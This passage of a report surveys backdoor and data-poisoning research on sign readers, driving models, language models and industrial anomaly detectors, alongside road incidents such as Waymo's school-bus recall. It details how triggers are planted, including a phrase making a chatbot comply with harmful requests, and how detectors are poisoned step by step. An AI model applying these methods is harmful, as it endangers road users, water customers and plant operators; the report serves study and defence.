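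The unstrengthened backdoor did modest damage. On signs with the trigger, the model was 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the honest model, though it was more accurate on clean signs. The attacker also could no longer choose which wrong answer the model gave. The new final layers had not been trained to classify signs with the trigger as speed limits, so the trigger only caused more errors.

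Strengthening the signal made the attack much more harmful but also easier to notice. For the version strengthened 20 times, the paper's text reports a 3 per cent loss in clean accuracy, but its table shows a loss of 4.4 points compared with the untampered model. A developer who downloads one base model and retrains it once might not notice the loss, because they have no untampered version to compare it with.

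### The model supply chain

This attack requires a developer to download the tampered model, so Gu and colleagues looked at how people obtained models in 2017. The Caffe Model Zoo, then a leading repository, listed 39 models on a wiki page. An attacker could edit the page to add a model or redirect an existing link. Twenty-two of the entries gave no hash, the digital fingerprint that lets a user check that a file hasn't changed. One popular model had a hash that didn't match the file on offer, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash.

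Those were the conditions in 2017, and they may not hold for any repository today. But a hash still shows only that the file is the one its publisher posted, and an attacker who publishes a tampered model can publish a valid hash with it. Gu and colleagues recommended trusted sources and digital signatures, which at least let the user see who is vouching for the file.

### Backdoors that the victim completes

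An ordinary backdoor targets a particular label, and transfer learning replaces the layer that holds the labels. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) argued in *Regula Sub-rosa* that an attacker therefore has only a short time to plant one, between the customer's retraining and the model's release. To get around this, they designed a latent backdoor, which is planted in the base model and stays inactive until the customer's retraining completes it.

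The attacker picks a label that the base model doesn't have but that a future user will probably add. In the road sign experiments, the base model recognised 43 kinds of German sign, and the future label was an American sign, such as the stop sign. The attacker alters the early layers so that any image with the trigger produces nearly the same internal values as a picture of an American stop sign. Then the attacker removes all trace of the new label from the base model, so a tester can't find a trigger there that leads to the stop sign label.

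Later, a developer retrains the base model on 17 kinds of American sign and keeps the early layers. The new final layers correctly learn to map certain internal values to "stop sign". The trigger produces those same values, so the final layers also classify any triggered image as a stop sign. In the main test, Yao and colleagues picked the target at random from the American signs. The retrained model classified every triggered image as that sign. Its accuracy on images without the trigger was 85.6 per cent, against 84.7 per cent for a model built from a base model without the backdoor.

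When the target is the stop sign, the car mistakes other signs for stop signs, which is the reverse of the misreading in *BadNets*. The danger is that the car will brake suddenly in moving traffic. The attacker also still controls which wrong answer the model gives after retraining, unlike in the earlier attack.

Yao and colleagues needed neither the victim's data nor access to the victim's training. In a separate test, they made the stop sign the target and prepared the backdoor using their own phone photographs of American stop signs. The attack again succeeded every time, and with just one photograph it succeeded in 67.1 per cent of cases on average. They call this a real-world attack, but they added the trigger to the images digitally, as a computed pattern in the bottom right-hand corner covering 4 per cent of the image. A sticker on a roadside sign would have to appear in the right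 part of a picture taken from a moving car.

The attack also depends on the victim leaving the early layers unchanged. Yao and colleagues tested this on a face recognition model with 16 layers and a latent backdoor in the fourteenth. When the victim retrained any layer before that one, the attack's success rate fell to zero. But many developers use transfer learning because they have little data, and retraining more layers on little data reduces accuracy. Tutorials from Google and Facebook at the time suggested retraining only the last layer.

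### Poisoned data with correct labels

A careful person checking the training data could spot and remove a stop sign labelled "speed limit". But Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, showed that an attacker can plant a misreading while leaving every label correct. They added a faint wave pattern to some training images of one sign, such as the 50 km/h limit. When they later added the pattern to images of other signs, the model often read those as 50 km/h limits.

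A backdoor is harder to plant with correct labels than with false ones. The model can learn a correct label from the sign itself and may ignore the waves that serve as the trigger, whereas a false label forces it to rely on them because nothing else in the image explains the label. If the attacker alters too many images, the model comes to depend on the waves and does badly on clean signs. Barni and colleagues estimate that the attack needs about ten times as many altered samples as attacks with false labels.

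The researchers altered 20 per cent of the images of the target sign, or about 200 of the 16,000 training images. The success rate ranged from 26 to 93 per cent, depending on the target sign and the strength of the waves during the attack. These figures overstate the attack's success because they average over only the seven kinds of sign easiest to fool, out of 16 in the dataset. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 95 per cent for every sign.

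So checking labels by eye helps against the easier attack but not against this one. However, the researchers added the waves to image files, and the waves covered the whole image. To do the same at a real junction, an attacker would have to interfere with the camera or its data.

### Vanishing riders, shifted lanes and graffiti

More recent studies attack models that do more than name a sign. The one most similar to the correct-label attack is *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026). It targets a world model, which takes a few frames of video and predicts the next ones. A second model, the planner, uses the prediction to choose a path. Shuai and colleagues took clips of eight frames and inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four. Nobody labels such clips, because the later frames serve as the correct answer. The researchers left those four frames as the camera had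 recorded them, with no rider.

The world model learned from the poisoned clips that such riders disappear. With 5 per cent of the clips poisoned and the rider visible in all four opening frames, the rider vanished from the prediction in 92.5 per cent of tests. In 90.3 per cent, the planner kept going when it should have slowed or stopped, although the attackers had not altered its training data. Both failures happened together in 86.2 per cent.

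The rider stayed in the prediction in the remaining 7.5 per cent of tests, but the planner kept going in over half of those, so the vanishing rider doesn't account for every failure. The pipeline was open-source research software running on recorded video, so the tests endangered no one. Still, the trigger is unsettling because it is also the person in danger. The attacker doesn't need to place anything on the road if yellow delivery riders already use it.

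Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used equally ordinary triggers, such as a traffic cone or a patch of mud. Depending on the version of the attack, the lane markings in the model's output vanish, shift sideways or rotate. Some of the researchers work at the carmaker Changan, so the industry is evidently interested. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movement of several nearby vehicles as its trigger instead of a marked object, and tests the attack in simulation.

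Vision-language models take camera images and a question in words, and reply in words. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, trained two such models for driving to give a harmful answer only when the image showed certain graffiti on a wall and the question was in another language, for example Chinese instead of English. Averaged across poisoning rates of 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent, the backdoor worked in 86.7 per cent of cases in the smaller model and 90 per cent in the larger one, and it was almost never triggered by mistake. On most measures, the poisoned models did better on clean questions than the unattacked ones, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra variety in the training data. A tester looking for a drop in performance would therefore not find the backdoor. To use it, an attacker would need to influence both what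 is on the wall and the language of the question.

Not every attack of this type works well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections, like those on a windscreen, as the trigger. They poisoned 10 per cent of the training images, and the success rate ranged from zero to 46 per cent depending on the model, the reflected object and the planted text. The backdoor made the model put a long irrelevant passage before its answer, to delay a decision such as braking. In one case the average answer grew from 177 words to 229, though even 177 words is too long to wait for before braking.

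### How many poisoned samples it takes

Most of these driving studies report the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set, usually between 2.5 and 10 per cent. For a carmaker with 10 million images, 5 per cent would be 500,000, which would be hard to add unnoticed. If an attack's success depends on that share, large datasets offer some protection.

Training a language model on more clean text doesn't seem to protect it from poisoned documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a trigger phrase that made a model produce gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough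 for any size of model, but 250 were enough for every size, even though the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

| Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues retrained finished models, which is closer to how a plant or carmaker would update one. They planted a phrase that made a chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

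The figure of 250 can't be assumed to hold for a sign reader. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and Anthropic, in its own account of the study, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The image studies don't settle the question either. In the digit experiment, for example, Gu and colleagues found that a higher share of poisoned images made the backdoor more reliable, but the original dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned images rose too. The language model results still make it unwise to assume that a large dataset will dilute the poison.

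### Do attackers have this kind of access?

Critics of this research object that it assumes attackers can do things no real attacker could. Yao and colleagues make this point themselves about ordinary backdoors. They argue that these attacks require control of the data or training, and so are unlikely unless the attacker trains the model professionally or supplies its data. The studies vary widely in how much access they assume an attacker has.

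| Study | Access the attacker needs | What must be in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, US signs | Control of the training | A small sticker on the sign |
| Gu and colleagues, Swedish signs | A base model that the victim downloads | The same sticker |
| Yao and colleagues | A base model whose early layers the victim keeps | A computed patch in one corner |
| Barni and colleagues | A fifth of the training images of one sign | Faint waves across the whole image |
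| Liao and colleagues | The training set, and knowledge of the model | A cone or a patch of mud |
| Shuai and colleagues | A small share of the video clips used for retraining | A rider in yellow |

The objection applies most strongly to an outside attacker. Anthropic, which reported that 250 documents are enough, accepts a version of it. It argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into the training set, since anyone who could guarantee that one poisoned web page would be included could make that page longer. The finding means that an attacker doesn't need many documents, but getting them into the training set is still the larger obstacle.

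The size of that obstacle depends on where the data come from. Language models learn from public web pages, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text. A carmaker collects video from its own fleet, which is much harder for an attacker to access. But contractors may label the video, and developers may add outside recordings or start from a public model. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply data for retraining, though researchers have studied that route less.

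Poisoning a model's training makes more sense for an attacker who wants to affect many vehicles and stay hidden than for one planning a single act of vandalism. One poisoned update can reach a whole fleet, and nobody can read the malicious instruction in millions of parameters, whereas a colleague reviewing ordinary code can find a line that makes a car ignore stop signs. For a single act of vandalism, simpler methods seem sufficient. A person standing at a junction with a Post-it note could instead cover the stop sign with a bin bag, which would fool human drivers too, and an insider who can alter an update could put the malicious instruction in ordinary code.

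The evidence for such attacks comes from researchers poisoning models they controlled, and none of these studies reports a planted backdoor in a vehicle on sale. That supports treating the threat as less likely than accidental forgetting. It is weaker evidence that nobody has tried to plant one, because a working backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

Frequent retraining can both raise and lower the risk of a planted misreading. Every update gives a supplier or insider another chance to plant one, but Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned data had been introduced. A developer who retrains only the last few layers can't rely on this effect, because any backdoor in the earlier layers is left unchanged.

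## What has happened on public roads?

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin, Texas. Waymo traced a dozen traffic citations to one of its software updates. This failure happened in a working fleet, unlike the backdoors that researchers plant in laboratories, and public filings describe it in some detail.

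A US school bus stops traffic with flashing red lights and a stop arm, a hinged stop sign that swings out from its side. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. Many of the Waymo cars stopped, then drove on while the sign was still out.

### How an update made the cars drive on

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then drive on to clear the path.

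The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new predictions may have been better on average, but the combination of the two caused the problem. An engineer who tested the new predictions only for accuracy could easily have missed it, because the mistake appeared in how another part of the software used them.

In its filing, Waymo blames the software release and doesn't mention training data or retraining. Developers can change a prediction method by retraining a model, rewriting code or both, and Waymo doesn't say which it did. The case is therefore good evidence that an update can make correct behaviour incorrect, much like a negative flip, but it can't show that retraining was the cause. The recall concerns cars that were already stopping or had stopped for the bus, so the fault wasn't simply a misread sign.

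The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known failure to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company committee approved an urgent update outside the normal schedule. The update stopped cars from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. After it passed validation, Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known failure.

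Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. The remedy was the November software update, so the recall did not add a second fix.

### Illegal passes before and after the fix

Austin has a fairly detailed count of illegal passes because its school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district recorded 19 by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025 (dates from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). Five of them came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The total was 24 by mid-January, and the district had issued 25 tickets by early March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Another car passed a bus on 25 March, according to the radio station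 Talk1370.

| Period | Illegal passes in Austin | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | 14 | Not yet installed |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | 5 | Reaching cars in stages |
| 18 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | On every affected car, according to Waymo |
| Mid-January to early March 2026 | 1 | Same |
| Rest of March 2026 | At least 1 | Same |

The later passes are better evidence of whether the fix worked than the five during the rollout, because the cars involved in those five may not have received it yet. The rate seems to have dropped from about 1.3 passes a week before the fix to 0.6 a week in the two months after it. But those two months included Thanksgiving and Christmas, when few school buses run, so the real improvement was probably smaller at first.

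Waymo linked only 12 citations to the behaviour in the recall, the earliest on 25 September. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's first 19 passes need another explanation. Some may have happened before the August release was in wide use, and others may have had a different cause. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that the cars treat a school bus like an ordinary stop sign, and that some hadn't stopped at all. A car can stop briefly and then go at a junction, but doing that at a school bus is illegal. A fix for cars that stop and then drive off too soon wouldn't necessarily help cars that never stop.

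The Austin school district told Waymo in a letter of 20 November that its updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Austin ISD, 2025). It demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesperson said in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that Waymo refused.

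Waymo argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do, but a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encounters a stopped bus. Austin's cameras still catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so human drivers break this law often. Waymo said its cars have thousands of encounters a week across the country. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a thousand would produce several illegal passes every week.

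### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the district tried to help Waymo gather better data. Hafezizadeh offered a car park and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The company described the purpose as "data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Hafezizadeh said the cars committed two or three more violations afterwards.

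Neither account says whether Waymo trained a model on the recordings, or whether any such model had reached the cars by the time of the later violations, so those violations don't show that extra training data failed to help. Four hours in a car park would also leave out much of what happens on a street. The cars could record how different lamps flash, but the recall concerned how a car determined that it was blocking someone, which depends on how the traffic around it moves.

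### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the passes after the fix had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on a four-lane street in Austin. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

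This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal board that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo said the November update changed how its cars balance waiting for a bus against blocking traffic. It's hard to see how that would have prevented a person from giving the wrong answer. The car cautiously stopped and requested human confirmation, but the person told it to go. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause of this or the other Austin incidents when it published the report in March.

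### The investigations at the end of 2026

NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, before Waymo installed the fix. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated that the investigation covered 2,000 vehicles. NHTSA was responding to a media report from Atlanta, where a Waymo car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around the bus.

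In December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to report how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which is needed for a comparison with human drivers. The agency also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, the role of remote assistants, and video showing where the software expected other road users to go. Full answers might show whether the August change involved retraining.

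The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026. It can't order companies to act, but manufacturers typically adopt its recommendations. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman allowed for up to 24 months. Koopman had already concluded that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

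On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the known passes in Austin came earlier, so NHTSA may be counting other cities, or passes that, like the first known failure, never led to a ticket. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, in a statement carried by The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

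In June 2026, Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its cars over two faults: entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These failures resemble the earlier ones, but that doesn't establish that they share a cause or that an update was to blame.

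### A rolling stop that engineers intended

The cars in Tesla's "rolling stop" recall of early 2022 also moved when they should have been stationary at a stop sign, but the cause was quite different. Tesla had built a feature into the test version of its Full Self-Driving software that let a car roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The feature applied only if the car detected no moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and the roads had low speed limits. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla switched the feature off with a software update.

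The Tesla software could break the law even when it read the sign perfectly, because its engineers had designed it to, so better sign recognition would not have helped. Tesla's engineers knew which feature to remove, whereas Waymo had to work out why its cars were leaving before it could write a fix, and some cars still passed buses afterward.

### Speed limits that cars misread

Production cars also misread speed-limit signs. Owner's manuals commonly warn that a sign reader may pick up the wrong limit, for example from a sign meant for a slip road. Such an error can come from the original training, the camera or an awkwardly placed sign, so it isn't by itself evidence of bad retraining.

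The better-known cases are deliberate. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the sign reader in a commercial car under real driving conditions. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 and began to accelerate. A newer version of the camera system did not make this mistake. Both cases involve adversarial inputs, so they show how fragile a sign reader can be but not how retraining affects it.

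### Stickers against four production cars

In 2017 and 2018, researchers put printed stickers and posters on real signs to make research models miss the signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Irvine, tested whether such attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they listed five models they might have used, including the Tesla Model 3 and Toyota Camry, but did not say which four they tested.

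The researchers designed the stickers using publicly available models, since an attacker normally can't see inside a carmaker's system. They then drove each car towards a stickered sign in a rooftop car park and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign when it should. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one car able to do both. The team tried every combination of three attack methods, two public models and five pairings of car and sign, testing each of the 30 combinations three times.

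Only two combinations worked, each in all three attempts, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original studies tried their attacks on research models the attacks hadn't been designed for.

The original figures were also poor predictors of which attack would work. A method from 2018 had succeeded only 18.9 per cent of the time against unfamiliar research models, yet one version of it fooled this car on every run. A method from 2022 had succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time, and its inventors had reported success on a production vehicle, but it fooled none of the four cars. Laboratory rates can therefore understate the danger to a particular car as well as overstate the danger to cars in general.

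The tests were limited to cars moving at 5 mph in bright sunshine, so a car starting 50 metres away had about 22 seconds to spot the sign. At 30 mph it would have had less than four seconds, and an attack might work better. The team also measured only the dashboard display, not braking.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars tested still registered the sign. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's position until they had driven past it.

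With this kind of memory, a sticker that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise register it. A false sign has to work only once. If an attack has the same chance x of working at each of m separate moments, then

chance that a real sign stays hidden = x^m

chance that a false sign registers = 1 − (1 − x)^m

For an attack that works half the time, the two chances soon move far apart.

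| Moments at which the car could register a sign | Real sign stays hidden | False sign registers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

The formulas treat each moment as independent, but a sticker that works in one frame will probably work in the next because the light and angle have barely changed. The real gap is therefore likely to be smaller. The researchers also applied the idea to measurements from research models. One 2019 method, given full knowledge of the model under attack, hid a stop sign in 87.1 per cent of frames on average, but its estimated chance of keeping the sign hidden from a car with memory was 45.1 per cent. The same study's method for creating a false sign had an estimated success rate of 87.6 per cent. The Irvine team did not test false signs on the four cars, so that part of the finding is based on calculation.

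Sign memory can't explain all the failed attacks either. Every sticker failed against the one car without this memory, and the car fooled by two of the stickers had it. Differences between the carmakers' models presumably matter too.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that retraining has made worse. If the new model misses a half-hidden stop sign in most frames but detects it for a second as the car approaches, a car with memory may still register the sign. If the model briefly mistakes a red billboard for a stop sign, the memory keeps the mistake until the car has passed. An update that causes many single-frame errors could therefore do less harm than its test score suggests if the errors are missed signs, and more if they are false detections.

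### Poisoned training in the road record

None of these cases is a confirmed road incident caused by poisoned training. Waymo attributed its failure to its own change, Tesla had chosen the rolling stop, and the sticker tests used cars whose training no one had tampered with. There is much stronger public evidence of accidental failures than of planted ones.

Recall filings may not be a good place to look for a planted fault. Waymo's filing identifies a dated release and a changed prediction method, which was enough for NHTSA to know which cars were affected. It doesn't include what data went into the release or who had access to it. If someone had poisoned an update, a filing with this level of detail could describe the resulting behaviour accurately without giving an outside reader any way to tell that it was deliberate.

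## How does the problem appear in power, water and industrial plants?

In a plant, the safety-critical input is usually a number whose meaning depends on the equipment. A pressure of 112 may be routine in one vessel and dangerous in another. A stop sign, by contrast, looks much the same at every junction, and anyone can check whether its label is right.

| Setting | Input that a model must read as dangerous | Possible result if it reads the input as normal |
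|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Pressure rising towards a vessel's limit | The vessel leaks or bursts |
| Power grid | Voltage sagging across a region | Operators act too late to prevent a blackout |
| Waterworks | Chlorine falling in the pipes | Contaminated water reaches customers |
| Control room | One serious alarm among hundreds | The operator attends to something else |

A drop in measured chlorine may be a sign of contamination, because harmful substances can react with chlorine, as Li, Malialis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift*. But a sensor that has slipped out of calibration can also show a drop. A detector that adapted to drops caused by contamination would learn to ignore contaminated water. The paper's detector treats a sensor offset as drift and adapts to it, while still raising an alarm for contamination. It outperformed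 other methods on two realistic water networks.

The models used in these plants are often anomaly detectors, which learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when readings depart from it. Plants have many recordings of normal operation and few of attacks or accidents, so developers commonly train these detectors on normal data alone. Nobody labels the readings one by one, so whatever the plant did during the training period counts as normal.

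### How much authority AI has now

CISA's examples of AI on the plant floor are mostly advisory. It says vendors increasingly build models into their devices, for example to predict a grid's frequency, and it expects future devices that can modify control. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that factories, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial sites. Neither he nor CISA counts installations, so neither source shows how often AI has direct authority over a process.

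The best-documented case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers first trained a model on a simulator built from plant data. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a score for the results. For six months, operators reviewed the model's suggestions and entered the accepted ones by hand. The model then took direct control, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active.

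In early 2022 the system ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product, using about 40 per cent less steam than under manual control. It has now been in service for more than four years, and an ENEOS manager reported no problems with it. Yokogawa developed the system with a Japanese university. Yokogawa (2023) called it the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, based on a research firm's search of public sources. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage, so the praise comes from interested parties, though the customer has little reason to keep using a controller that doesn't work. Google had already announced in 2018 that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres.

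The ENEOS column also shows that plant models don't always need frequent retraining. Yokogawa said the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. Neither account mentions retraining after the model took control. The four years are therefore good evidence that AI can run a carefully chosen process, but not of how a retrained model would behave there.

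### Why plants retrain their detectors

Anomaly detectors are usually harder to keep up to date because normal readings change as pumps wear, deposits narrow pipes, technicians recalibrate sensors and managers change raw materials. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an earlier study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same equipment. The process had changed so much between the two recordings that a detector trained on the old data was useless on the new data.

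*Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) describes two main ways to keep a model up to date as data changes. Passive methods update the model continuously. Active methods check incoming data for a change, using a statistical test or a threshold, and update the model only after finding one. An active method at least gives an engineer an occasion to ask what changed, while a passive method or a fixed weekly schedule updates the model whether or not anyone has asked.

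### An alarm line that follows the pressure

An invented example shows what can go wrong. The pressure in a vessel averages 100, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of readings fall between 98 and 102. The detector raises an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which is 106. It retrains every weekend on the past week's readings:

alarm line = last week's average + 3 × 2

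Then a filter starts to clog, and the average pressure rises by 1 each week towards the vessel's design limit of 115. The table shows how many of each week's 168 hourly readings exceed each line, assuming the readings vary independently around the week's average and nobody shuts the process down.

| Week | Average pressure | Retrained alarm line | Readings above it | Readings above the original line of 106 | Readings above a fixed trip at 115 |
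|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 106 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 101 | 106 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 105 | 110 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 10 | 110 | 115 | 1 | 164 | 1 |
| 11 | 111 | 116 | 1 | 167 | 4 |
| 15 | 115 | 120 | 1 | 168 | 84 |

The alarm line trails the pressure by a week, so it is 5 above the average instead of 6. Operators get roughly one alarm a week instead of one a month, and the rate never rises after that. From week 11, the alarm line is above the design limit. Someone looking at a three-month chart of the pressure would see the climb at once, but operators can't tell from the detector's alarms that week 10 is any worse than week 2.

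A fixed trip, which shuts the process down at a set limit, doesn't retrain. In this example it would most likely act in week 10 and almost certainly by the end of week 11. The original detector would have given much earlier warning, with 52 alarms in week 5, so retraining removed that warning. But if the plant had deliberately moved to a higher, safe pressure, the original detector would have sounded almost constantly. Retraining is the obvious fix for that, but the detector can't distinguish a safe change from a dangerous one using the weekly readings alone.

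They also can't show whether the rise is natural. An intruder who nudges a valve setting to raise the pressure by 1 a week produces the same table. Another might leave the real pressure at 100 but falsify the readings so they climb to 110. After ten weeks the detector accepts 110 as normal, and the intruder can raise the real pressure to that level without setting off the usual flood of alarms. A fixed trip still protects against excessive real pressure in this case if it has its own sensor.

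The intruder has to raise the readings slowly to avoid attention. If they rise by 3 a week, the alarm line is only 3 above the average, and about 11 readings a week exceed it. The average then reaches the design limit in five weeks instead of 15, but operators are more likely to investigate.

### Poisoning a detector at a small waterworks

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai tested this kind of attack on data from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days that include 36 attacks, with 51 sensor and equipment values recorded every second. The researchers picked seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level. In one, the sensor shows a low level when the tank isn't low, so the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

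The detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reproduce them. After training on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings closely and strange ones badly, so a large error raises an alarm. The detector was regularly retrained only on readings that hadn't set off an alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor and fed the same false values to the controller and the detector.

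The simpler of the two attack methods works much like the creeping pressure. The attacker's software tries a false reading halfway between the normal one and the final target. If the detector would raise an alarm, the software tries a smaller step. Once the detector accepts a reading, the next retraining includes it, and the software repeats the process from that reading. The second method calculates how each false reading would change the retrained detector's parameters and picks the readings that help the final attack most.

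| Successive readings the detector examines together | Attacks hidden, halfway method | Poisoned samples needed | Attacks hidden, calculated method | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1 to 31 | 5 of 7 | 1 to 9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4 to 35 | 5 of 7 | 5 to 21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5 to 39 | 4 of 7 | 9 to 11 |

Each poisoned sample is a sequence of readings. Longer sequences made poisoning harder but slightly weakened ordinary detection. A lower alarm threshold also made poisoning harder. At the standard threshold of 0.2, on data scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, two of the attacks needed only one or two samples, so the researchers tested those two and one other at 0.1. The table shows these results. They found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 on this dataset without causing false alarms, which suggests that a plant could make poisoning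 much harder just by lowering its detector's threshold.

These tests favored the attacker, who knew the detector's parameters and retraining schedule and worked on recorded data, where the tank never responded to the false readings. Kravchik and colleagues point out that many attacks, especially on artificial signals, needed more poisoned data than the detector's original training set contained. In a real plant, ordinary changes in the process could undo the poisoning before it was finished, or an operator could notice it.

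### When the attacker knows less

Two years later, *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) repeated the tests on two other sets of water data. Both methods again hid the attacks at most settings. One of these attacks falsified a tank level to make the plant add more chemicals to the water.

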